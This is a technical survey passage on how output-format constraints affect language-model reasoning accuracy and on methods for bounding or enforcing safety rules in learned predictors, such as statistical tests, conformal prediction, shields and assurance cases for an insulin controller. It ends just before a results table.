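*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that restricting a model's output format significantly reduces its reasoning ability, and that stricter limits usually reduce it more. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76 percent in free text, 75 percent when asked for JSON and 49 percent when the prompt also specified a schema. For Llama 3 8B, the scores were 75, 65 and 49 percent.

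These drops came from instructions in the prompt, without a mask. Tam and colleagues also tested JSON modes, which they assumed work by masking, and found a large drop on a task that requires joining the last letters of several words. But in that task GPT-3.5 Turbo always wrote the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered without reasoning first. With GPT-4o mini in OpenAI's newer schema mode, accuracy was 3 points lower than in free text on the mathematics problems, 1 point lower on a task about swapped objects and 3 points higher on the last-letter task.

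Will Kurt replied that weak prompts and badly designed schemas had caused the decline. Geng and colleagues reran the three tasks with Kurt's prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, with a reasoning field before the answer. All four programs they tested matched or beat the accuracy of free decoding. Guidance did best, raising accuracy from 50.7 to 54.0 percent on last letters, from 52.6 to 55.9 percent on swapped objects and from 80.1 to 83.8 percent on mathematics. They published the benchmark through the Guidance project, but the result doesn't depend on Guidance alone.

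### Room to reason

A grammar that permits only the final answer can limit what a model can compute. If the answer must be "yes" or "no", the model must solve the problem in a single token, and its fixed number of layers allows only a fixed number of sequential steps. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) prove in *CRANE* that it can then solve only problems in a restricted class called TC⁰. Deciding whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another is probably outside that class. The TC⁰ limit applies only to grammars with finitely many valid outputs. If the grammar allows reasoning before the answer, a suitable model can carry out any computation with a polynomial number of steps.

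Their method, also called CRANE, applies the mask only between two markers. The model writes its reasoning without the mask, then writes an opening marker, a formula under the grammar and a closing marker. Banerjee and colleagues tested nine models on mathematics problems whose answers are formulas. The table shows the percentage of correct formulas for four of the models.

| Model | Answer only, no mask | Answer only, mask | Reasoning, no mask | CRANE |
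|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 26 | 30 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 12 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| QwQ 32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

The mask itself did little harm, changing answer-only accuracy by between −1 and +5 points across all nine models. CRANE was 2 to 10 points more accurate than free reasoning, partly because fewer of its formulas had syntax errors. Some formulas still had them, since the guarantee applies only if the model writes the opening marker and finishes the formula before the token limit.

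Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found that room to reason also matters when a prompt requests the format and no mask enforces it. On hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o was correct 56 percent of the time in free text and 17 percent when asked for JSON containing only the answer. Adding one reasoning field to the JSON raised accuracy to 59 percent.

Other methods separate reasoning from format differently. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) switches from free to constrained output partway through an answer, and *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) has the model write a free draft before the constrained version.

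### Separating the mask from the prompt

A developer who wants JSON usually asks for it in the prompt as well as applying a mask. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effects of the request and the mask separately on science questions, mathematics and logic puzzles. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, each with a reasoning part and an answer part. The table shows the average change from free text, in percentage points, with the models' separate thinking mode turned off.

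| Model | Accuracy in free text | Format requested | Format requested and masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
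| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The first six models, whose weights are public, averaged 61.5 percent accuracy in free text, 57.3 percent with the request, and 55.7 percent with both the request and the mask, so the request caused most of the loss. Letting these models answer freely and then convert the answer in a second call significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two, but roughly doubled the number of tokens.

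The three newer commercial models lost no accuracy when asked to answer in a particular format. The mask caused a severe failure in one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, but only in formats other than JSON. In XML, its mathematics score fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholder sentences instead of doing the calculation. Lee and colleagues think its training for structured output covered only JSON.

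By contrast, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes more of the accuracy loss in three open models to the mask than to the request for JSON. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while the mask lowered it by 1.2 points on Qwen3 8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. Masking raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in JSONSchemaBench, so the loss must depend on the prompt, schema or scoring as well as on the model. A developer can determine the mask's effect only by testing the intended combination with and without it.

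### A proof that masking does no harm

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking cannot make a correct answer less likely if the prompt and the preceding reasoning stay the same. The proof follows from the formula for masked probabilities, which divides the probability of a valid correct string by Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ, where no factor is above 1.

This is compatible with the distortion described earlier. Suppose the correct answer is the only valid string that starts with B. The model writes it 9 percent of the time without constraints, 10 percent with masking and 91 percent with the exact correction, so masking helps a little, but much less than the exact correction does.

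The proof counts any answer in the wrong format as incorrect. Geng and colleagues give the example of a model that would write "89,000" when the grammar allows only digits. The mask blocks the comma, and the model might continue with another zero and write 890000. A person would have accepted "89,000", so the mask can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The proof also doesn't cover a mask on the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues made models begin with "Let's think step by step", which usually improved accuracy but lowered it by 6.6 points for one model on competition mathematics.

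In their main experiments, they kept the prompt and format fixed and tested masks that enforce both the format and known facts about the answer. Masking consistently matched or beat free decoding. For example, when a second model extracted last-letter answers from the same free reasoning, masking raised accuracy from 60.7 to 66.1 percent for Qwen3 1.7B and from 86.8 to 89.9 percent for Qwen3.5 9B.

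### Schema size and token limits

Long schemas can lower accuracy even when they leave room for reasoning. Fan compared a short JSON schema with a long one that had fields for the known values, the approach, and every step with a check. With the long schema and a limit of 2,048 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on hard mathematics fell from 88.7 to 52.5 percent, and almost half its answers hit the limit. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its accuracy was 84.0 percent. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 62.3 to 34.3 percent without any answers hitting the limit, so the limit cannot explain its drop.

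With the short schema, neither model lost more than a point. This probably explains why Lee and colleagues, who also used short schemas, saw no loss in Claude Haiku 4.5.

Fan argues that stronger models have capacity to spare for formatting, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well with the long schema and in free text. But when Fan later repeated one long-schema test, Sonnet scored 60 and 63 percent instead of 93. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service. Whatever the cause, the claim that formatting doesn't reduce strong models' accuracy needs more testing.

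*Prove What You Can* (2026) shows that a complex schema need not reduce accuracy. The paper asks five models, including Grok 4.3 and GPT-5 Nano, to break logic problems into structured steps. Each part of the schema starts with a free-text reasoning field. Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, accuracy was within 0.1 points on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others.

### When the grammar rules out wrong answers

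Constraints help most when they exclude errors that the model would otherwise make. Tam and colleagues found that JSON mode often improved classification, and that it significantly raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on a task with 49 possible diagnoses. When Banerjee and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on translating English into logical formulas, a mask over the whole output raised accuracy from 32 to 39 percent, and CRANE raised it to 46 percent. The share of formulas that a logic program could read rose from 57 to about 86 percent with either method.

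Nguyen and colleagues gained more accuracy from masks that encode facts about the answer than from masks that enforce only the format. In the last-letter task, for example, the answer to a question about four names must have exactly four letters. Adding such a rule improved accuracy by up to 17.4 percent. Enforcing the rule takes almost no computation, and a developer can write it without knowing the answer.

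A grammar is dangerous if it excludes the correct answer. If a schema allows only 49 diseases, the model can't correctly diagnose a patient whose disease isn't listed, and its output will look as valid as any other. Adding a "none of these" option lets the model avoid a false diagnosis, but the grammar can't ensure that the model chooses it when it should.

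## Guarantees that hold with high probability, and checks during use

Many predictors are too large for a verifier, and some run on a company's servers, where outsiders can't inspect the weights. Without a proof, a developer can still use random tests to bound how often a predictor breaks its rule, or check each output before anything acts on it.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a predictor breaks its rule on a share p of inputs, and a developer tests it on n inputs drawn independently from the conditions of use. The chance that none of the tests shows a violation is

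(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn)

If p is 3/n or more, the chance of n clean tests is at most e^(−3), just under 5 percent. So after n clean tests, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that p is below 3/n. Drug-safety specialists use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

With 10,000 clean tests, the bound on the violation rate is 0.03 percent. A glucose predictor that makes a forecast every five minutes makes 288 a day, so this bound allows about one violation every 12 days. Lowering the bound to one violation a year would take about 315,000 clean tests. If one of the 10,000 tests shows a violation, the bound rises to 0.047 percent. Fixing the predictor and repeating the same tests does not restore the original bound, because the developer has fitted the predictor to those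 inputs.

The tests must also be independent. Two forecasts made five minutes apart for the same patient share most of their inputs. If violations depend mainly on the patient, 10,000 forecasts without a violation from ten patients count as only ten tests, and as many as 26 percent of patients could have violations.

Each test of the insulin rule is easy to run, but collecting enough independent histories is harder. For each test, the developer takes a recorded history and compares the forecasts at two doses, so no patient has to receive either dose.

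Testing alone cannot practically establish very low failure rates. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, point out that aviation standards allow a critical function to fail at most once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical testing cannot establish such rates even for ordinary software.

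### When a controller searches for favourable predictions

The bound applies only if the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs. A controller that uses the predictor can break this assumption, because its actions can affect which inputs the predictor receives.

Suppose a predictor wrongly gives an excellent forecast for 0.03 percent of doses, and a controller compares 100 doses and picks the one with the best forecast. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 forecasts is wrong in this way is

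1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3 percent

The controller will then probably choose that dose, because its forecast looks best. With a decision every five minutes, this happens about every three hours instead of every 12 days. Errors at neighbouring doses usually occur together, so the real increase would be smaller. Searching over doses still makes errors more common in use than in testing.

The search can also lead to inputs unlike any in the training data. Zhu and Burer (2025), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, study restricting the search to a region near the data, such as the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the training inputs. Their version also uses the predicted outputs and the objective value, and in their tests it usually gave smaller prediction errors at the chosen solution. However, with 100 or more input variables, new data points almost never fall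 inside the convex hull, so this restriction can exclude good solutions.

A developer can also test the predictor and controller together. The zero-failure bound then applies to the controller's decisions, as long as the test runs are independent and resemble real use.

### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, build a statistical test into training. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

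Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the training data, a(D) is the predictor that the algorithm returns, and g measures unwanted behaviour, with values of zero or less being acceptable. The permitted chance of failure, δ, is often 5 percent. A typical algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a single candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the safety test.
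3. Use the other part to calculate an upper bound on g for that candidate, with confidence 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

For example, suppose a glucose forecast may be more than 50 mg/dL too high in at most 5 percent of cases, and the candidate makes this error in 2 percent of the n cases in the safety test. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives an upper bound on the true rate of

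0.02 + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 cases, the bound is 5.9 percent and the algorithm returns nothing. With 5,000 cases and the same 2 percent rate, the bound is 3.7 percent and the candidate passes. Student's t-test usually needs fewer cases but assumes that averages are approximately normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that depend on such approximations quasi-Seldonian.

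The test data must not be used to choose the candidate, because the candidate that looks safest among many may have done well on those data by chance. For the same reason, the guarantee no longer holds if a developer keeps trying new candidates on the same test data until one passes.

An earlier version of the paper, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), states that it is generally impossible to guarantee that machine learning will never produce undesirable behaviour. This is true of behaviour that depends on unknown facts about the world, such as how often a patient's glucose will be low. But if a rule concerns only a predictor's inputs and outputs, a verifier can sometimes prove that the predictor always follows it.

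Thomas and colleagues tested a Seldonian algorithm on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The algorithm could change the formula for mealtime insulin doses only if the data gave enough confidence that low blood sugar would not become more common. In 200 trials, it never returned a formula that made low blood sugar more common. An ordinary algorithm often did, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. To provide the guarantee, the Seldonian algorithm needed one to five months of data before it changed the formula. Because the safety measure was an average over days, a formula could pass the test and still cause dangerously low blood sugar on rare days.

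In another experiment, they predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian university students from entrance exams. Three ordinary methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with about 95 percent confidence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same split and safety test to training language models.

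### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to the predictions of any trained model. Suppose a developer measures the size of a glucose predictor's error on each of 99 calibration examples that were not used in training. If a new example comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 errors. The chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error is therefore at least 90 percent. If the 90th smallest error is 60 mg/dL, the true glucose level will be within 60 mg/dL of the forecast at least 90 percent of the time.

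This guarantee doesn't require an accurate model, though a poor one gives wide intervals. It holds only on average over all cases. In the data Kushner and colleagues used, 6 percent of glucose readings were low, so intervals with 90 percent coverage could miss every low reading.

Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, use these intervals when a program searches for the cheapest design that meets a learned constraint. The true relationship between the design x and the outcome is unknown, so the program uses a model h(x). Instead of requiring only that h(x) lie within the limits, they require the whole interval

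h(x) ± q · u(x)

to lie within them. A second model, u(x), estimates how large the error is likely to be for each design, and calibration sets q. If an outcome must be at least 50 and the margin is 4, the prediction must be at least 54.

They prove that a design accepted by this check meets the true constraint with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the permitted failure rate. This result needs an assumption beyond those of ordinary conformal prediction. To see why, suppose 900 of 1,000 possible designs are bad. If α is 10 percent and good and bad designs are calibrated separately, the check may accept up to 90 bad designs. If it also accepts 60 of the 100 good ones, 60 percent of the accepted designs are bad.

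Ovalle and colleagues rule this out by assuming that, given whether the design is truly good, passing the check is independent of having an interval that contains the true outcome. This assumption is strong because a bad design that passes the check always has an interval that misses the true outcome, so the two events can be independent for bad designs only if none ever passes. Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption could fail, but argue that some such assumption is unavoidable because the calibration data determine which designs the program can choose.

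The method nevertheless worked well in experiments with α = 10 percent and 100 optimization problems for each task. One task was to design a chemical reactor with a product flow of at least 50. The conformal method met the true constraint at least 90 percent of the time with every type of model tested, while a single model without a margin never reached this rate. The conformal method's solutions were about 7 percent worse in objective value than those of the heuristic alternatives, but it was about 100 times faster than methods that embed a collection of neural networks in the optimization problem.

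The other task was to choose cheap food baskets that people would find acceptable. Only the conformal method reached 90 percent, with a loss in objective value of about 1 percent. The "true" acceptability came from another neural network, so the result doesn't show how real recipients would respond.

### Choosing how far to depart from a safe policy

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, address the effects of searching more directly. A policy is a rule, which may involve chance, for choosing actions. Their method starts with an old policy whose risk is acceptable and a new one optimized for performance. It limits the probability of each action to

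min(new probability, β · old probability)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the old policy takes an action 1 percent of the time and the new one takes it 20 percent of the time, β = 5 reduces the new probability to 5 percent before rescaling. A very small β gives almost the old policy, and a very large one gives almost the new policy.

The risk for any β can be estimated from the old policy's data by giving more weight to actions that the new policy takes more often than the old one does. But choosing the largest β with an acceptable estimate would favour estimates that happen to be too low. The method therefore starts with the smallest β, raises it step by step, and stops when a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the risk exceeds the limit. Prinster and colleagues prove that the average risk then exceeds the limit by at most an amount that depends on how much the chosen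 β would change if one data point were replaced.

They tested the method on an artificial task that resembles designing biological molecules. Without the method, the share of invalid designs rose above 80 percent. The method controlled this share, and moderate limits (above 60 percent) led to slightly better designs than no limit, probably because fewer evaluations were spent on invalid ones. The exact weights in the theorem take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations that the proof does not cover.

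The guarantee is also weaker than a Seldonian one in one respect. It limits the risk averaged over the calibration datasets a developer might have collected, so an unlucky dataset can still lead to a policy whose risk is too high. A Seldonian algorithm limits the probability of that outcome.

### Statistical certification

Levy and Perl propose a way to certify predictors without access to their weights. An authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of input changes the predictor must tolerate. A developer then estimates the failure rate with the existing methods RoMA and gRoMA, and the predictor passes if an upper bound on the rate is within the limit.

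RoMA makes many randomly changed copies of an input, for example by adding noise to an image, and records the highest score the predictor gives any wrong class on each copy. It fits a normal distribution to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong class would score high enough to cause a failure, even when failures are too rare to observe directly. gRoMA extends this to a whole class, such as "pedestrian detected", by averaging the results for a random sample of inputs and adding a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

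On small ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1 percent of exact counts and took less than 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours. This agreement doesn't show that the fitted curve is accurate for failures as rare as one in a billion. The formal guarantee also doesn't apply when the scores fail the test for normality even after transformation, which happened often when researchers introduced typing errors into text for language models.

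Levy and Perl illustrate the framework with an automatic braking system and a limit of one failure in a billion hours, but they don't report certifying a real system. The sample size would be a serious obstacle. For a margin of one in a billion at 99 percent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires

n = ln(100) / (2 · (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 · 10¹⁸

images. Testing a million images per second would take about 73,000 years. The framework is therefore practical only for much higher failure rates, or with a statistical bound better suited to rare failures.

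### Checking each output during use

A system can also enforce a rule while it runs. Before acting on an output, it checks the rule and, if the output fails, does one of three things:

- correct the output, for example by moving it to the nearest permitted value
- use a simple, trusted rule instead
- abstain and hand the decision to a person

These checks work with a finished predictor of any size, as does a correction layer added after training. The check and the replacement provide the guarantee, and the predictor affects only how often the system needs them.

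Rules about a single output are usually quick to check. For the insulin rule, a controller that compares 20 doses has already computed 20 forecasts, so checking that the forecasts never rise with the dose adds almost no delay. If they do rise, the controller can ignore the predictor and keep the pump at its preset rate. The check covers only those 20 doses. If 1 percent of decisions fail it, the controller will use the preset rate about three times a day, and the patient's glucose control will depend partly on how good that rate is.

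The replacement must also be safe in the current situation. Abstaining doesn't help a car that is about to hit something if no driver can take over in time. Like the controller repairs described earlier, the check may have to act several steps before the danger, which requires a model of the car and its surroundings.

Run-time checks can also support a proof by confirming that each input lies in the domain the proof covers. Levy and Perl suggest a similar monitor for their certificates. The monitor would switch a vehicle to a low-risk manoeuvre in conditions that the certification did not include, such as extreme weather.

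### Verification-guided shielding

A shield is a program that checks each action of a controller and replaces any action that would break a safety rule. Developers can generate one automatically from a logical specification and a model of the environment. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) measures how much time shielding takes and presents a way to reduce it.

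They trained more than 250 neural networks to steer a simulated agent around obstacles and selected the best five. None of the five had a collision in 100 trials, but a verifier found inputs for each network on which it would act unsafely. The zero-failure bound for 100 trials allows a collision rate of up to 3 percent. In a later test without a shield, the five networks had collision rates between 0.21 and 0.62 percent.

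The shield prevented all collisions. It replaced only 5 to 11 percent of the actions, but checking every action made the controllers 31 to 40 times slower. Verification-guided shielding avoids some of these checks:

1. A sampling method divides the input space into boxes that seem safe and boxes that may be unsafe.
2. A verifier tries to prove that the network is safe in each box that seems safe. If it finds a counterexample, that box joins the unsafe ones.
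3. A clustering program merges the unsafe boxes, of which there were about 60,000 on average, into fewer and larger ones that are quicker to look up.
4. During use, the shield checks an action only if the current input is in one of the unsafe boxes.

Merging may add some safe inputs to the unsafe boxes, which adds time but does not weaken the guarantee. The table compares the same controllers' running times with and without a shield. The second task is to steer a robot through an unknown space.

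| Task | Running time, shield always on | Share of steps checked by guided shield | Running time, guided shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31–40 times | 29–45% | 13–22 times |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4–4.8 times | 1–62% | 1.5–3.6 times |

The slowdown depends heavily on the rules. These shields enforced 1,000 logical formulas, and a shield with fewer would be faster. Verifying each Particle World network took 1.4 to 2.3 hours on a computing cluster, but this was needed only once, before use. Corsi and colleagues skipped the verifier in Mapless Navigation to save time, so the guarantee there is only probabilistic.

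### Shielding robots that use large models

Verifiers cannot handle the large vision and language models that now control some robots. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, by Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), presents FEARL, a system that splits such a controller into two parts. A large model processes images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network also receives readings from safety sensors, such as distances to obstacles, and outputs the robot's action. Verification covers only the small network, but it covers every list of numbers the large model could send, so the result holds even when the large model's output is wrong.

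The table shows how a guided shield affected robots in simulation. With the shield, there were no violations in any task.

| Task | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield | Actions replaced | Input space certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.09% | 99.4% |
| Indoor, custom model | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0.12% | 78.9% |
| Indoor, pretrained model | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 1.13% | 91.2% |
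| Outdoor | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0.74% | 82.7% |

In three tasks, the shield reduced the success rate by at most 2.4 percentage points. With the pretrained model indoors, it reduced success by about 12 points, although it replaced only about 1 percent of the actions. An indoor run can last 500 steps, so this rate can mean several replacements per run, and a safe replacement may still take the robot away from its goal. The pretrained model also had a larger certified region than the custom controller, so the size of the region does not predict how often the shield will act, which depends on where the robot spends its time.

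FEARL's certificates are themselves statistical. The sampling method aims to ensure, with 99.99 percent confidence, that at most 0.5 percent of the certified region is unsafe. The robot could still encounter unsafe inputs more than 0.5 percent of the time, because that figure is a share of the input space. If the robot spent all its time in 1 percent of the space and the unsafe inputs happened to be there, they could make up as much as half of what it encounters, and the shield would not check its actions at those inputs.

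On a real robot, the shielded controller had no collisions in 18 runs, compared with a collision rate of 27.8 percent without the shield. Both versions reached the goal in 61.1 percent of runs. The difference is encouraging, but 18 clean runs are compatible with a collision rate of up to about 15 percent. The shield also relies on accurate sensors and can enforce only rules about things those sensors can measure. For example, a distance sensor can help a robot avoid a wall but can't detect that a glass is too close to the edge of a table.

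## Choosing and justifying a predictor where errors cause harm

A developer can build a rule into a predictor, prove after training that the predictor follows it, estimate how often the predictor breaks it, or check each output against it during use. To choose among these options for a product that could hurt someone, the developer has to answer five questions. Their order matters because, for example, there is no point in proving that a predictor follows a rule if the rule is wrong.

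1. Is the rule a requirement or a preference?
2. Is it true of the world throughout the input domain?
3. How strong a claim does the use need?
4. Which method can deliver that claim?
5. Is the remaining accuracy good enough?

### From the rule to the method

A rule is a requirement if no gain in accuracy could justify breaking it. For example, a controller that chooses insulin doses must never predict that more insulin will raise blood glucose, because that error can lead to a dangerous dose. For a program that summarises last month's records, the same rule is a preference, and a fixed penalty in training is enough.

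The insulin rule is true of the drug's effect when everything else stays the same, but not of everything that follows a dose. If a dose drives glucose too low, many patients eat sugar, and an hour or two later their glucose may be higher than after a smaller dose. A developer who wants to choose doses should keep the rule and state that it holds food fixed. A developer who wants to forecast what will actually happen has to narrow the domain or rewrite the rule, since the rule is false in part of the domain. People who know the subject should review the rule before training starts, because a verifier cannot detect that a rule is wrong.

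How strong a guarantee a predictor needs depends on how much harm one violation can do and whether anything would catch it. If a person reviews every output and mistakes are easy to reverse, a statistical bound may be enough. Nobody reviews each dose a pump gives a sleeping patient, so the pump needs a proof over the whole domain or an automatic check on every output. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) likewise argues that the evidence should match the risk and how far people rely on the system. If someone fully and independently checks a tool's outputs, the tool may not need formal approval.

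The choice of method then depends mostly on the form of the rule and the size of the predictor:

| Rule and predictor | Method to try first | What the guarantee leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on a single output | Correction layer | Errors within the limits |
| Output must rise or fall with an input | Network design that fixes the direction | The size of the effect |
| Other rules, small trained network | Verifier | Rounding in the deployed program |
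| Other rules, verifier finds no proof | Certified training or repair, then another attempt at a proof | Accuracy on ordinary inputs |
| Network too large for a verifier, or secret weights | Check on each output, with a safe fallback | Rules that a single output cannot reveal |
| Rule about unknown facts, such as how often glucose will be low | Statistical safety test | Conditions that differ from the test |

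Whether the remaining accuracy is enough depends on which errors the method adds. In an example from *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021), an aircraft takes a certain action during flight only if a computed quantity is below a safety threshold. The original simulation is too computationally heavy to run in flight, so the paper replaces it with a small neural network that provably never underestimates the quantity. The aircraft then acts only when it is safe to do so, though less often than it safely could. This tradeoff is good as long as not acting is also safe.

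### When the constrained predictor is less safe

Suppose a pump uses one predictor both to choose doses and to warn of low glucose, and a patient has 200 episodes of low glucose a year. An unconstrained predictor misses 10 of them and also breaks the insulin rule once a year, which leads to a wrong dose. A constrained predictor never breaks the rule, but its forecasts are less accurate at low glucose and it misses 20 episodes. If a missed warning does harm a and a wrong dose does harm b, the yearly totals are

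10a + b for the unconstrained predictor and 20a for the constrained one

The constrained predictor is safer only if a wrong dose is more than ten times as harmful as a missed warning. Proving that it follows the insulin rule cannot establish this, because the rule does not cover missed warnings. The developer could avoid the trade-off by using the constrained predictor for doses and the other one for warnings.

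Certified image classifiers are a more extreme case. At a radius of 8/255, the competition's normal-width network classified 57 percent of unaltered photographs correctly and provably resisted small changes on 35 percent. The best ordinary networks classify 99 percent of unaltered photographs correctly. Suppose an attacker alters some of the photographs and the ordinary network gets all of those wrong. If we count only proved answers for altered photographs, the certified network would be right more often only if the attacker altered more than about 54 percent of all the photographs.

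A false rule can do harm directly. Suppose a drug's true benefit is 2 at a dose of 5 mg, 6 at 10 mg and 1 at 20 mg, and a developer wrongly requires that the predicted benefit never fall as the dose rises. If the three doses are equally common in the data, the closest permitted predictions are 2, 3.5 and 3.5. A program that uses these predictions to find the best dose would rate 10 mg and 20 mg equally, although 20 mg has only a sixth of the benefit. Verification would not catch this error, because the predictor does obey its specification.

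### Should a proved violation bar a predictor from use?

On a stricter view, nobody should release a safety-critical predictor with a known violation. Engineers normally treat a known way to break a safety requirement as a defect to fix before release. A low violation rate in tests is weak reassurance, because a controller that searches over inputs, a new group of users or an attacker can make a rare input common. Aviation's record supports this view. According to Levy and Perl, no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178, a standard that requires developers to trace and test every requirement.

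A predictor that violates its specification may still be worth using. Some violations are harmless, like the ACAS Xu advisory scores that broke a rule but turned out to be acceptable. Others happen only on inputs that never occur. Barring a predictor can also leave people worse off. For example, a patient may have to work out every dose by hand.

A ban would also favour predictors that nobody can analyse, because it would reject a small network with one known counterexample but allow a huge network with thousands of undiscovered ones. To prevent this, the ban would have to cover every predictor without a proof, which would exclude nearly all large networks. The statistical certificates that Levy and Perl propose would work for large networks too, though not for the very low failure rates that aviation requires. These certificates also separate measuring the failure rate from the value judgement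 of how high a rate to accept.

The strict view is most convincing when a violation can occur in use, could cause harm and would go uncaught. A developer who knows of such a violation has little excuse for releasing the network unchanged, because they can usually repair it, exclude the inputs that cause the violation or add a check. For other violations, the developer can record the counterexample and the reason for accepting it, so that others can challenge the decision.

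### From a safe predictor to a safe system

A proof about a predictor does not establish that its inputs are correct. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of wrong readings from a single sensor. The software, which contained no neural network, did what its designers had specified, so a proof that it met its specification would not have prevented the crashes.

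The controller can also dose badly even when its forecasts are good. Rapid-acting insulin works for several hours. If a controller uses forecasts that extend only 30 minutes and decides every five minutes, it can keep adding doses whose full effect falls beyond the forecast, even if every forecast responds to insulin in the right direction.

A change of population affects some rules more than others. Insulin lowers blood glucose in both children and adults, but a rule that a certain meal must raise the glucose forecast by at least 20 mg/dL could be right for a child and wrong for a large adult. Accuracy can fall in a new population even if the rule still holds. In aviation, EASA warns that a function approved for one airport may need approval for another, and it lists the steps that a developer must repeat after a change of domain, purpose, development software or hardware.

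Retraining changes a network's weights, so a proof about the old weights doesn't apply to the new ones. If the network's design guarantees the rule for all weights, the guarantee still holds after retraining, but the developer has to test accuracy again. Aviation companies currently avoid the problem by not retraining models in service. In a panel discussion reported in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace explained that engineers freeze a model once they have trained and verified it, and Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation called safe updating "the next big question".

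### An assurance case for an artificial pancreas

An assurance case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, present a preliminary one for an artificial pancreas, which combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a controller. Their argument leads from the hazard to the evidence in six steps:

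1. The hazard is that the device makes dangerously low or high glucose more frequent or more severe.
2. The device is safe if the sensor, the pump and the controller are all safe. The case assumes this for the sensor and the pump.
3. The controller is safe if its forecasts are right and its dosing program responds safely to them. For example, the program must stop insulin when actual or predicted glucose falls below a threshold.
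4. The forecasts are right if their average error is small and they reflect how the body works. For example, insulin must lower glucose and meals must raise it.
5. A formula about the network's inputs and outputs expresses each of these facts about the body.
6. Tests measure the error, and a verifier checks the formulas.

The case leaves one goal without an argument, namely that the predictor stays safe once it is inside the device.

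Bagheri and colleagues simulated 30 patients for 40 days and discarded ten whose records contained impossible negative glucose values. They trained a network with layers of 8, 8 and 6 units to forecast glucose at six points over the next 30 minutes from an hour of glucose, insulin and meal values. Its RMSE was 3.03 mg/dL, well below their limit of 12. But when they first checked the formulas, over the full range of the data, the network violated every one.

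They then narrowed the ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error until some of the formulas held. They also checked a larger network, with 128 and 64 units in its first two layers. The table shows the results they published:

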